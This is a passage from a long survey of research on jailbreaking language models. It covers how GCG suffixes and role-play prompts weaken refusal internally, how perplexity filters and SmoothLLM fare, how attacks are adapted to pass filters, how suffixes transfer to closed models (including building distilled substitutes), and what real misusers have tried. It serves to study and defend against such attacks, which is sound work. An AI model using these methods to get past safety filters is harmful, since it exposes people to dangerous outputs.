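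Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model, with no suffix, with a random suffix and with an adversarial one. The refusal direction stayed strong with the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level seen with harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request, but the adversarial suffix shifted much of their attention to itself. They tested only one adversarial suffix on one model and do not present this as a full explanation.

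*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* supports the same account with far more suffixes. The researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the markers before the reply in 1,000 successful attacks, and the attacks consistently failed. When they copied the attention output at those markers from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, most of the failed attacks succeeded. On the models tested, the jailbreak therefore depends mainly on how the suffix affects those few tokens.

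The paper measures this influence with a dominance score. Let $Y$ be everything that attention adds to the last of these markers in a given layer, and let $Y_S$ be the part that comes from the suffix:

$$D_S = \frac{\langle Y_S,\, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The scores of a prompt's parts add up to 1, so a suffix with a score of 0.8 would supply four fifths of the total. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other suffixes in the comparison, including a hand-written jailbreak that demands an agreeing opening. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to score higher, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 in the most informative layer. The relationship held even among attacks that the model refused, so a high score isn't simply a result of the attack succeeding.

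Based on this understanding, the researchers built a defence that weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the markers. GCG's success fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on general tests dropped by at most about two percentage points. The test used existing suffixes, so it doesn't show how well the defence would hold against a search that took it into account. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

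GCG doesn't work on every model, which limits how widely the explanation applies. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective on both models in the study, so the researchers used suffixes from an existing collection instead.

### What a readable jailbreak does inside the model

Role-play prompts seem to interfere at a similar point. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They compared the model's internal states for the two, first with the plain requests and then with both inside the same role-play prompt. If $r$ is the difference between harmful and harmless in the plain case and $\delta$ is the difference under role-play, their measure is

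$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta,\, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

A score near 1 means role-play left the difference between the harmful and harmless requests intact, and a score near 0 means role-play nearly erased it. When a jailbreak worked, the score stayed high at the words of the request but fell where the answer began. The model still distinguished the two requests, but the distinction had less effect on its response. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed selected internal changes, the model refused again, which is evidence that those changes helped to cause the jailbreak.

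To learn why particular prompts work, they also split each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, and tried all eight combinations of including or leaving out each part. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when the others were present. A person reading a successful role-play prompt may therefore find no single sentence that made it work.

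Other evidence suggests that models still partly detect harmful content when an attack succeeds. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) collected successful attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3, including attacks by GCG and PAIR. The attacks suppressed certain attention heads in early layers, but other heads in middle layers still responded to the harmful content. Suppressing eight of the early heads raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to over 95%. Yin and colleagues caution that real attacks may also work in other ways. They also pooled the attack methods, and only 554 of about 10,000 attempts met their criteria, so the study provides little evidence about how GCG and PAIR differ.

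Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether one explanation could cover many jailbreak methods. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods and trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict success from a model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on attack methods seen in training, and more than 80% of the time on three of the five models. On a method left out of training, their average accuracy was usually below 70%, and some did worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

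This doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies. Many attacks may weaken refusal but do so in different ways. If so, a defence that monitors refusal could apply to both kinds of jailbreak, while one trained to recognise the features of known attacks would probably miss new ones.

A prompt can also be readable word by word while its harmful meaning forms only inside the model. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses ordinary sentences to make a model treat a harmless word as a stand-in for a harmful one. In Llama 3 8B, the early layers still represented the word's usual meaning, and the harmful meaning appeared only in later layers. The refusal direction had the most effect at a layer before this change. Yona and colleagues suggest that the model checks for harm too early, or that a mixture of the two meanings is strong enough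 to produce a harmful answer but too weak to trigger a refusal.

### How a program measures oddness

Most automatic checks for garbled text use perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, where a language model gives token $x_i$ the probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ after the tokens before it,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{1/n}$$

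Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. On average, the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens. If each of the four tokens had a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be 10,000.

GCG's loss also sums negative log probabilities, but only those of the reply's opening words. The standard search doesn't penalize unlikely prompts, so the suffixes usually come out garbled.

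A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. Because perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, a long readable passage can hide a short garbled one. If 80 tokens of normal text have a perplexity of 10 and a 20-token suffix has one of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 40. Some filters therefore score a short stretch of text at a time.

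### Two filters against PAIR and GCG

Chao and colleagues tested both kinds of attack against a perplexity filter and against SmoothLLM. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the benchmark's plain harmful requests. In their tests, SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt, randomly altered 10% of the characters in each copy, ran them all and took a majority vote on whether the responses were jailbreaks. The target models date from 2023 and early 2024. The GCG suffixes for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from a search on Vicuna.

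| Target model | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | PAIR | 88% | 81% | 39% |
| | GCG | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PAIR | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| | GCG | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 51% | 17% | 10% |
| | GCG | 57% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 48% | 40% | 25% |
| | GCG | 4% | 0% | 1% |

The filter stopped almost all GCG attacks but had little effect on PAIR attacks against Vicuna and GPT-4. Readable prompts do not always pass, though, as the filter stopped two thirds of the PAIR attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-3.5. Some of PAIR's more elaborate prompts may have exceeded the filter's threshold, which was based on short, simple requests.

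SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success much more than the perplexity filter did. A person can still understand a story with a few typing errors, but the exact wording of a jailbreak may affect a model more than a human reader. SmoothLLM also takes a majority vote across altered copies of the prompt, which magnifies any weakness in the attack. If an attack works on each copy independently with a probability of 80%, it succeeds on a majority of ten copies about 97% of the time, but at 40% it does so only about 17% of the time.

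Chao and colleagues ran a static test, replaying attacks they had made against undefended models. The results apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. GCG might still find a suffix that passes it if the search were designed to look for one.

### Comparing attacks under one fluency limit

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) required every prompt to pass the same perplexity filter, and they adapted each attack to it. The filter was part of their threat model, a description of what an attacker can do and what defences the attacker faces.

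Their filter doesn't use a neural network. It uses counts of how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and online discussion. If $C$ is a count, the estimated probability of token $w_n$ after token $w_{n-1}$ is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The filter calculates the perplexity of every run of eight tokens, which contains seven such pairs, and rejects the prompt if any run reaches 38,276. The threshold lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. Because the counts don't depend on the target model, the researchers could hold every attack to the same standard, and they could also look up exactly which pairs made a prompt unusual.

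The original GCG attacks almost never passed this filter. Boreiko and colleagues adapted GCG by allowing only swaps that kept the suffix under the limit, and PAIR by discarding any prompt that failed the filter. They also tested PRS, which adds a suffix to a hand-written template and improves the suffix through random swaps. The table shows success rates on 300 harmful requests, first without the limit and then for the adapted attacks under it. The average covers ten open models from 2023 and 2024.

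| Attack | Average of ten models | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% → 82% | 82% → 63% | 97% → 96% | 98% → 95% |
| GCG | 28% → 24% | 36% → 24% | 10% → 7% | 70% → 60% |
| PAIR | 13% → 13% | 4% → 2% | 4% → 3% | 19% → 17% |

Optimised attacks therefore lost little effectiveness when the search took the filter into account, and both GCG and PRS still did better on average than PAIR. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that discrete optimisation clearly outperforms attacks written by language models, even under a fluency limit. The PRS result supports this less clearly because a person wrote its template. GCG has no human-written template, and it beat PAIR by 11 percentage points.

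The limit is also very loose. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text, which is still below the limit. The filter checks only neighbouring pairs, so a suffix can pass if each pair is plausible, even if the whole makes no sense. These results show that GCG can get past a lenient filter, but they don't show that it can produce text a moderator would take for normal writing.

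A stricter filter blocks more attacks but also rejects more legitimate text. In a smaller test with 50 requests, Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, and PRS's success rate on Llama-2-7B then hardly rose above 25%. At that threshold, a service would annoy its users by rejecting one normal message in twenty. Even with the lenient threshold, the filter rejected 29% of the harmful requests after translation into German and 69% after translation into Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English. It would presumably reject innocent messages in those languages about as often.

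Filters that use a language model's own perplexity were no better than the pair-counting filter at stopping PRS, but they made the attack require more compute. On the same 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% of the time with either type. The median compute was 34,200 TFLOPs with no filter, 51,700 with the pair-counting filter and 234,000 with the model-based one. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this increase creates a false sense of security, since a model can look robust merely because testers lack the compute to run the attack. That is a good reason not to rely on a model-based filter in an evaluation, but in practice there is still some value in making an attack take more than four times as much compute as it would against the pair-counting filter.

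### How researchers combined the two kinds

The simplest way to make an optimised suffix more readable is to include fluency in what the program minimises. If $\mathcal{L}(q)$ is the usual loss for suffix $q$, the new objective has the general form

$$\mathcal{L}(q) + \lambda \log \mathrm{PPL}(q)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary search. A higher value produces more natural text but leaves less freedom to find a jailbreak. AutoDAN, an attack published in 2023, works roughly like this. (An unrelated attack from the same year has the same name.) According to *Deciphering the Chaos* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), balancing the two aims takes careful tuning.

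Li and colleagues instead left GCG's search unchanged and asked a language model to translate the finished suffix into readable text. The model interpreted the fragments, then wrote a natural prompt based on that interpretation. Average perplexity fell from about 2,000 to about 14.

The translations drew on traces of meaning in the gibberish. One suffix contained what looked like a request to explain an unrelated topic after the main answer, and the target model's response included a promise to do so. Another seemed to specify a tone and format, which the model used. The 2023 paper that introduced GCG had reported a similar case, a suffix with a fairly clear instruction to repeat the first sentence and begin with "Sure". The search had started from arbitrary text and had no readability term, so it had found a recognisable prompt-level tactic on its own.

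It is harder to tell how much of a suffix's effect comes from this meaning. Li and colleagues told the translating model what the suffix achieved and encouraged it to use its imagination, so the model may have invented a good jailbreak instead of recovering the one in the suffix. A successful translation doesn't show which happened. The attention studies suggest another explanation, that the suffix works by drawing attention away from the request. Both could be true, since an instruction might draw attention away more effectively than random tokens.

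PRS combines the two kinds in the other direction, adding optimised tokens to a human-written template. The template supplies a tactic that already works to some extent, and the token search strengthens it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* helps explain why this is effective. When the researchers started GCG from hand-written jailbreaks instead of the default text, the suffixes dominated the model's attention from the start of the search, and most became more universal.

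Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies*, combined GCG with PAIR. In each round, GCG computes a suffix from the conversation so far, the attacker model then writes a new prompt, and the target model receives the two together. On Llama 3 this succeeded 91.6% of the time, compared with 58.4% for PAIR alone. The combined attack also got past two defences that had blocked the separate attacks: Gradient Cuff, which checks for unusual gradients linked to refusal, and JBShield, which checks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal states.

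The hybrid loses much of PAIR's appeal because it needs a model's weights to compute the suffix, uses far more computing per round, and ends each prompt with text that a perplexity filter could catch. It shows that the two kinds of attack can make up for each other's failures, but the comparison isn't fair because the effort isn't equal.

A person can also combine prompt-level and token-level methods. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) describes a test on requests where GCG suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5. One member of the team had 30 seconds per request to reword the readable part, and nearly all of the attacks then succeeded. The changes were simple, such as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions. The team had some success against Claude 2 when they first played a word game with the model to replace key terms in the request.

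The rewording test involved only one person and one model, which is now very old, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the suffix. It still matters for interpreting failed attacks. An automated token-level test keeps the request fixed, so it can record a failure where the attack would have succeeded after a trivial rewording that someone with no technical skill could make.

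### Whether the division is now a scale of fluency

These methods produce text that covers much of the range between gibberish and normal prose. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured the perplexity of suffixes from four attacks, averaged over six target models. The AutoDAN in this table is the second attack of that name. LIAR, the paper's own method, has the small model GPT-2 continue the harmful request in many ways and tries the results.

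| Attack | Average perplexity of the suffix | Success with one suffix | Success within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 94,619 | 86% | – |
| AutoDAN | 117 | 81% | – |
| AdvPrompter, a model trained to write suffixes | 29 | 46% | 87% |
| LIAR | 2 | 33% | 79% |

The more fluent attacks succeeded less often per attempt, but they could generate a new suffix in a fraction of a second, while GCG took about 15 minutes. The methods also differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't prove that readable text is inherently weaker. The figures also depend on how researchers measure perplexity. Beetham and colleagues scored only the suffix, which may be one reason their average for GCG is so much higher than the 2,000 that Li and colleagues report for garbled prompts.

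A perplexity scale is more useful than two categories for someone setting up a perplexity filter, because it shows roughly which attacks a given threshold will stop. It is less useful for telling how an attack was made. Best-of-N, which repeats a request with random changes to its text, does not optimise tokens, but Beetham and colleagues class its perplexity as high. LIAR and PAIR both produce fluent text, although LIAR adds words after an unchanged request and PAIR rewrites the request.

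A prompt can also be fluent with or without revealing its purpose. GCG and LIAR both leave the harmful request in plain view, so a moderator who reads the prompt can see what the user wants, however strange or natural the suffix looks. A message from the middle of a Crescendo conversation may be fluent and contain no sign of the goal. A perplexity filter would pass both LIAR's prompt and the Crescendo message, but a person or a classifier that checks meaning would be much more likely to catch LIAR's.

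## Whether an attack found on one model works on another

A tester outside the company can't run GCG on a closed model, because the search needs the model's weights. The tester has to build suffixes on an open model, the substitute, and hope they also work on the closed one. PAIR can attack a closed model directly, but an attacker may still prefer to develop prompts on another model and send the target only the finished ones.

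Attackers copy a suffix from one model to another as text. The second model may split that text into different tokens from the ones the search found, so it is surprising that suffixes work on other models at all.

### The 2023 results on closed models

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes to test this. They optimised two on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and the third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. Each search ran for 500 steps on 25 requests. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to closed models of the time, with these success rates:

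| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain instruction to open by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
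| Success with any of these suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures, in the last row, allow up to four attempts per request, one with each of the three suffixes and one with the suffixes joined. For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight replies to each prompt, which gave up to 32 chances. The fourth row is a better guide to what a single suffix could do. Joining the suffixes worked much better than using one on GPT-3.5 but worse on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification.

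Claude 2's low rate may not be entirely due to the model. Zou and colleagues noticed what looked like a filter in the chat interface that blocked some requests before the model processed them.

### When the search runs too long

A suffix can become too specialised for the substitute model. During the search on all four open models, success against the closed models rose in the first half of the run, while the loss was falling quickly, then declined in the second half as the loss levelled off. Zou and colleagues describe this as possible overfitting. The search may first find text that weakens refusals in many models and then start to exploit quirks of the models it is running on.

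In newer work, Xiao and colleagues made suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried them on seven other models. One 500-step run gave an average success rate of about 53%. Their method, which combines many short runs with new criteria for choosing a finished suffix, gave about 69%. On GPT-3.5 the rate rose from 43.3% to 80.5%. When they used short runs but still chose the suffix by lowest average loss, the average was only about 56%, so most of the improvement came from the new criteria, as it did on Llama 2 itself.

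Having the lowest loss is also a poor sign of which suffix will work best on other requests. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested 15 suffixes on requests other than the ones they were made for. Those with a loss of 1.5 or more, which would normally count as failed searches, succeeded 71.3% of the time. The most successful suffix had a loss of 2.04, though the sample is small.

### Suffixes that did not carry over

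Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the GCG procedure with 13 open models and found that the suffixes transferred inconsistently, although the 2023 results had led many people to believe that they work on almost any model. They measured how much a suffix increased the share of harmful answers, which excludes requests the model would have answered anyway. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used to find them, which should have made success easier.

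Suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco had no effect on average on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes made on the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. The resistant models had all had preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which answers are better. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers were much easier to break.

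The search itself was part of the problem. Suffixes made on Llama-2-13B-Chat increased harmful answers from that same model by only four percentage points on average, so there was little effect to transfer. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and a longer or better search might have found more effective suffixes. They claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

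They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusions from either result because OpenAI might have patched its models or added filters without announcing it. The concern was reasonable, since Zou and colleagues had shown OpenAI their results before publication.

Even a small change to a model can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction between open models and lightly retrained versions of them. The retraining was part of a defence against suffix searches, though, so an ordinary update might have less effect.

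### Whether similar models share weaknesses

Zou and colleagues suspected that using Vicuna as the substitute had helped their attack succeed on the GPT models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was in some sense a distilled model, one trained to imitate another. Researchers already knew that attacks on image-recognition models transfer more easily between distilled models than between independent ones. If the same is true of language models, the attack's low success rate on Claude 2 may be partly due to how different Claude 2 was from Vicuna.

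This can't be the whole explanation, because the Vicuna suffixes also worked on PaLM-2, and adding Guanaco to the search greatly increased success on Claude 1. Zou and colleagues proposed a better test: making similar copies of other models and seeing whether attacks on the copies transferred more often.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a test of this kind on open models. They first compared 20 models, using 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests, and took ten replies to each prompt. A jailbreak's strength was the average score of its ten replies, and its success was the highest score. To measure how alike two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest internal states. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in models $A$ and $B$,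 the similarity is

$$m(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

If half of each prompt's neighbours are the same in both models, the similarity score is 50/150, or about 0.33. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

This could be a coincidence of how developers train related models, so the researchers also increased the similarity themselves. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours in 100. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student, including GCG suffixes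 made specifically for it, worked better on the teacher in all three pairs they tried.

That is good evidence for the Vicuna explanation, although Angell and colleagues tested only open models as teachers. It also means an outsider could build a better substitute for a closed model by asking it only harmless questions, which would be hard for the company to notice.

Testing a copy of a model can still give misleading results. Meade and colleagues trained a copy on the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the original. GCG broke the copy within a few steps, but the original was much harder to break. A suffix strong enough for the copy could therefore be too weak for the original.

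### Why readable prompts may travel better

Chao and colleagues compared PAIR and GCG by sending prompts that had worked on one model, unchanged, to other models. The table gives the share that worked again.

| Attack and source | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1.2 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, from GPT-4 | 71% | 2% | 65% | – | 2% | 0% | 44% |
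| PAIR, from Vicuna | – | 1% | 52% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GCG, from Vicuna | – | 0% | 57% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Out of the original 100 requests, PAIR's Vicuna prompts worked on GPT-3.5 for about 46 and GCG's for about 32. PAIR's count is close to the 51 it achieved by attacking GPT-3.5 directly. On GPT-4, the counts were about 24 for PAIR and 2 for GCG. GCG's percentage on GPT-3.5 is slightly higher than PAIR's because it is based on only the 56 requests for which GCG had succeeded on Vicuna, while PAIR's is based on 88.

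The comparison put GCG at a disadvantage because Chao and colleagues used suffixes made for one request on one model and took them from the last step of the search, when overfitting is most likely. Zou and colleagues had trained theirs on many requests and several models, and even the suffixes they trained only on Vicuna had a 34.5% success rate on GPT-4. But they tested an earlier version of GPT-4, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

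Chao and colleagues believe, but did not test, that PAIR's prompts transfer better because they work through meaning. Models learn from similar data, so a story that misleads one may mislead another. Some evidence supports this explanation. GCG came closest to PAIR on GPT-3.5, whose outputs were used to train Vicuna, while PAIR kept more of its success on less closely related models. Zou and colleagues also noticed, informally, that suffixes trained on more models and requests tended to contain more recognisable instructions. A search for suffixes that work on several models may favour what those models have in common, including the meaning of ordinary words.

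But an attack doesn't transfer just because both models understand it. Claude 2.1 could presumably understand PAIR's stories as well as Gemini Pro could, yet none of them worked on it. The target must also have a similar gap in its safety training. Unreadable attacks can exploit a shared weakness too, since Angell and colleagues made GCG suffixes transfer better by making two models more alike. One possible explanation for both results is that an attack transfers to the extent that two models process its text in the same way, and that models differ less on ordinary prose than on strings that are rare or absent in their training data.

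The prompts PAIR found by attacking GPT-4 also worked more often on GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro than the prompts it found by attacking Vicuna. Prompts that can break a more resistant model may be stronger. The 48 requests that succeeded on GPT-4 may also have been easier.

### Evidence from newer models

The clearest recent test of whether suffixes transfer between models involves prompt injection, not jailbreaking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on seven other models. They succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time within the Qwen family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, strings made for a single task worked 1.9% of the time, while universal ones worked 7.7% of the time.

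Ehghaghi and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred modestly between models in the same family. On Qwen3-8B, suffixes built on a small model succeeded for 15% of requests from one standard set and 6% from another. The small model was probably Qwen2.5-0.5B, which the results table, discussion and appendix all name, although one passage on methods names an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The suffixes succeeded for almost every request on the 0.5B model itself, but the searches were short and gave them little time either to overfit or to become strong.

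Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary GCG suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded 44.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model from 2025. This may not be a true counterexample, because the Gemini model might have answered many of the requests without any suffix. That would explain why two other versions of GCG scored almost the same there, 43.2% and 41.7%, although the three versions ranged from 43% to 72% on GPT-3.5.

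Readable attacks have done better on recent models. In *David vs. Goliath*, Kachman (2026) trained an attacker model to write messages that get an AI agent to misuse its tools. It succeeded 67.0% of the time on the Qwen2.5 agent it had trained against and 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, without further training. The attacker's skill transferred, but it could write new messages for each target, which makes this a less demanding test than sending a fixed prompt. The attacks it learned were mostly short, instruction-like phrases, not long persuasion.

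A jailbreak can also work unchanged on the next version of a model. FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on the new model without modification, which shows that the developer had not fixed a known weakness. Because the two models presumably have much in common, this result doesn't show that the jailbreak would work on other companies' models.

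A September 2026 CyberScoop podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, seems to suggest that suffix transfer is still a general problem. Its summary mentions jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but gives no dates, models or success rates. The guest, Matt Fredrikson, was one of Zou's co-authors in 2023 and may have been describing that work.

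### What a failed transfer means for a closed model

A failed transfer can be misleading. Suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but when Zou and colleagues searched on that model directly, they found a suffix that worked on 84% of new requests. If Llama 2 had been closed, a tester who could search only on the other models might have concluded that it was immune to this kind of attack.

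A suffix can fail on a closed model because the model is robust, because the suffix was weak to begin with, or because it overfitted to a substitute model too different from the target. A filter may also have blocked the request before it reached the model. The filter still protects users of that service, but the block isn't evidence that the model itself is robust, and the company may also offer the model without the filter. The failure is therefore good evidence only that this suffix, in this form, did not work on that service on that day.

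A tester can learn more from a failed transfer by first confirming that the suffixes work on new requests to the substitute. The tester can also use several substitutes, including one trained on the target's harmless answers, and try suffixes from different points in the search. If all the suffixes fail, an outsider with similar resources would probably fail too. Someone who obtained the weights could still succeed, and only a search on the model itself can test that.

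A successful transfer is easier to interpret than a failed one. If a suffix makes a closed model give harmful answers that it otherwise refuses to give, the model has a real weakness, however the attacker found the suffix.

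## How closely each kind of test resembles real misuse

A stress test can be realistic in one way and unrealistic in another. A criminal might use exactly the tester's method and get a worthless answer, or might want the answer but be unable to run the attack. How closely each kind of jailbreak resembles real misuse therefore depends on whether a real attacker would use it, could afford it and get the access it needs, and would find the answer helpful.

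### What caught misusers have tried

Companies that monitor their own services publish some of what they find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes the observed jailbreak attempts against Gemini, Google's chatbot, as basic and based on publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly reports only a "handful" of attempts. In one case, an organised hacking group pasted a public jailbreak prompt into Gemini and added instructions to encode text from a file and write it to an executable program. Gemini supplied Python code to convert between data formats, then refused to write the same code in another language. Fortune (2025) describes a group trying different public jailbreak prompts to get more Python code.

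This is the fixed-template method, which Chu and colleagues found almost useless against Llama 3. By 2026 some groups were writing their own cover stories. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how UNC2814, a group looking for flaws in internet routers and file-transfer software, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert on embedded devices. PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, carried a fixed prompt that gave Gemini a harmless persona to get past its safety filters. PAIR's prompts resemble these because Chao and colleagues included role-play and claims of expertise among the strategies in its instructions. However, the May report doesn't describe anyone running a loop like PAIR's.

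An appendix to the same report matches the observed behaviour to a standard list of attack techniques. The only behaviour it lists under jailbreaking is the use of expert personas and false stories. The report mentions no optimised suffix. It says misusers mostly do what other users do, which is research and troubleshooting. Much of this work may need no jailbreak, and neither kind of test would measure it.

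Such reports cover only the cases a company detected and chose to publish. In one case from May, Google concluded that criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a system administration tool. Google based this on the style of their code, which included textbook explanations and an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini, so it would have had no prompts to examine and no way to tell whether the criminals had needed a jailbreak. Someone who attacks an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any company.

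Company reports probably miss readable jailbreaks more often than garbled ones, because garbled text is easier to flag than a plausible story. This makes the absence of suffixes from those reports more informative. Researchers can also use decoys to study attackers. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI agents that the company set up to watch how real attackers behave, although decoys only attract people who go looking for such systems.

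### Whether attackers would run an optimiser

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), published seven months before GCG, argued that researchers had developed many powerful algorithmic attacks on machine-learning systems, but real attackers mostly used simple tactics. Security staff had therefore not made defences against the algorithms a priority. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) adds that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. A GCG run on a model's weights has this weakness because it leaves out the filters and account checks around a commercial service.

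Another problem with GCG as a model of real misuse is that anyone with the weights it needs also has easier options. They can retrain the model to stop refusing, as Panfilov and colleagues did with 22 models, or remove the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. A criminal would therefore want a suffix mainly for attacking a closed model, but suffixes transfer unreliably to those.

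Only one person has to compute the gradients for a suffix, because anyone can then copy the text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic and took its GCG suffixes from an existing collection. *Claudini* showed that AI agents can now write the optimisers too, so an attacker needs less skill to make new suffixes.

Some optimisers also work without the model's weights. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), published in 2026, uses only black-box access to search for a prefix that gets a request past screening classifiers. Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's deployed classifiers and obtained 135 prefixes from one search. When they combined these with 25 harmful biology prompts, the classifier let through 92% to 100% of the exchanges on the three Claude models it protected, though that count could include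 exchanges in which the model itself refused. The researchers conclude that a well-resourced attacker could do the same. An outsider would also have to keep their accounts open during the search, which Anthropic's own staff presumably did not have to worry about.

More people can now use optimised attacks than in 2022, but that doesn't show that misusers do use them. Someone who can get an answer with a cover story has little reason to try an optimised attack.

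### What a low-skill attacker could do to DeepSeek

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, from May 2026, comes much closer to the behaviour in Google's reports. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when asked directly. The researchers then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's official paid service.

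| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that simulates an unrestricted test mode for developers | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| An invented user with special authorisation | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The user's message and the system message, which holds the application's standing instructions |
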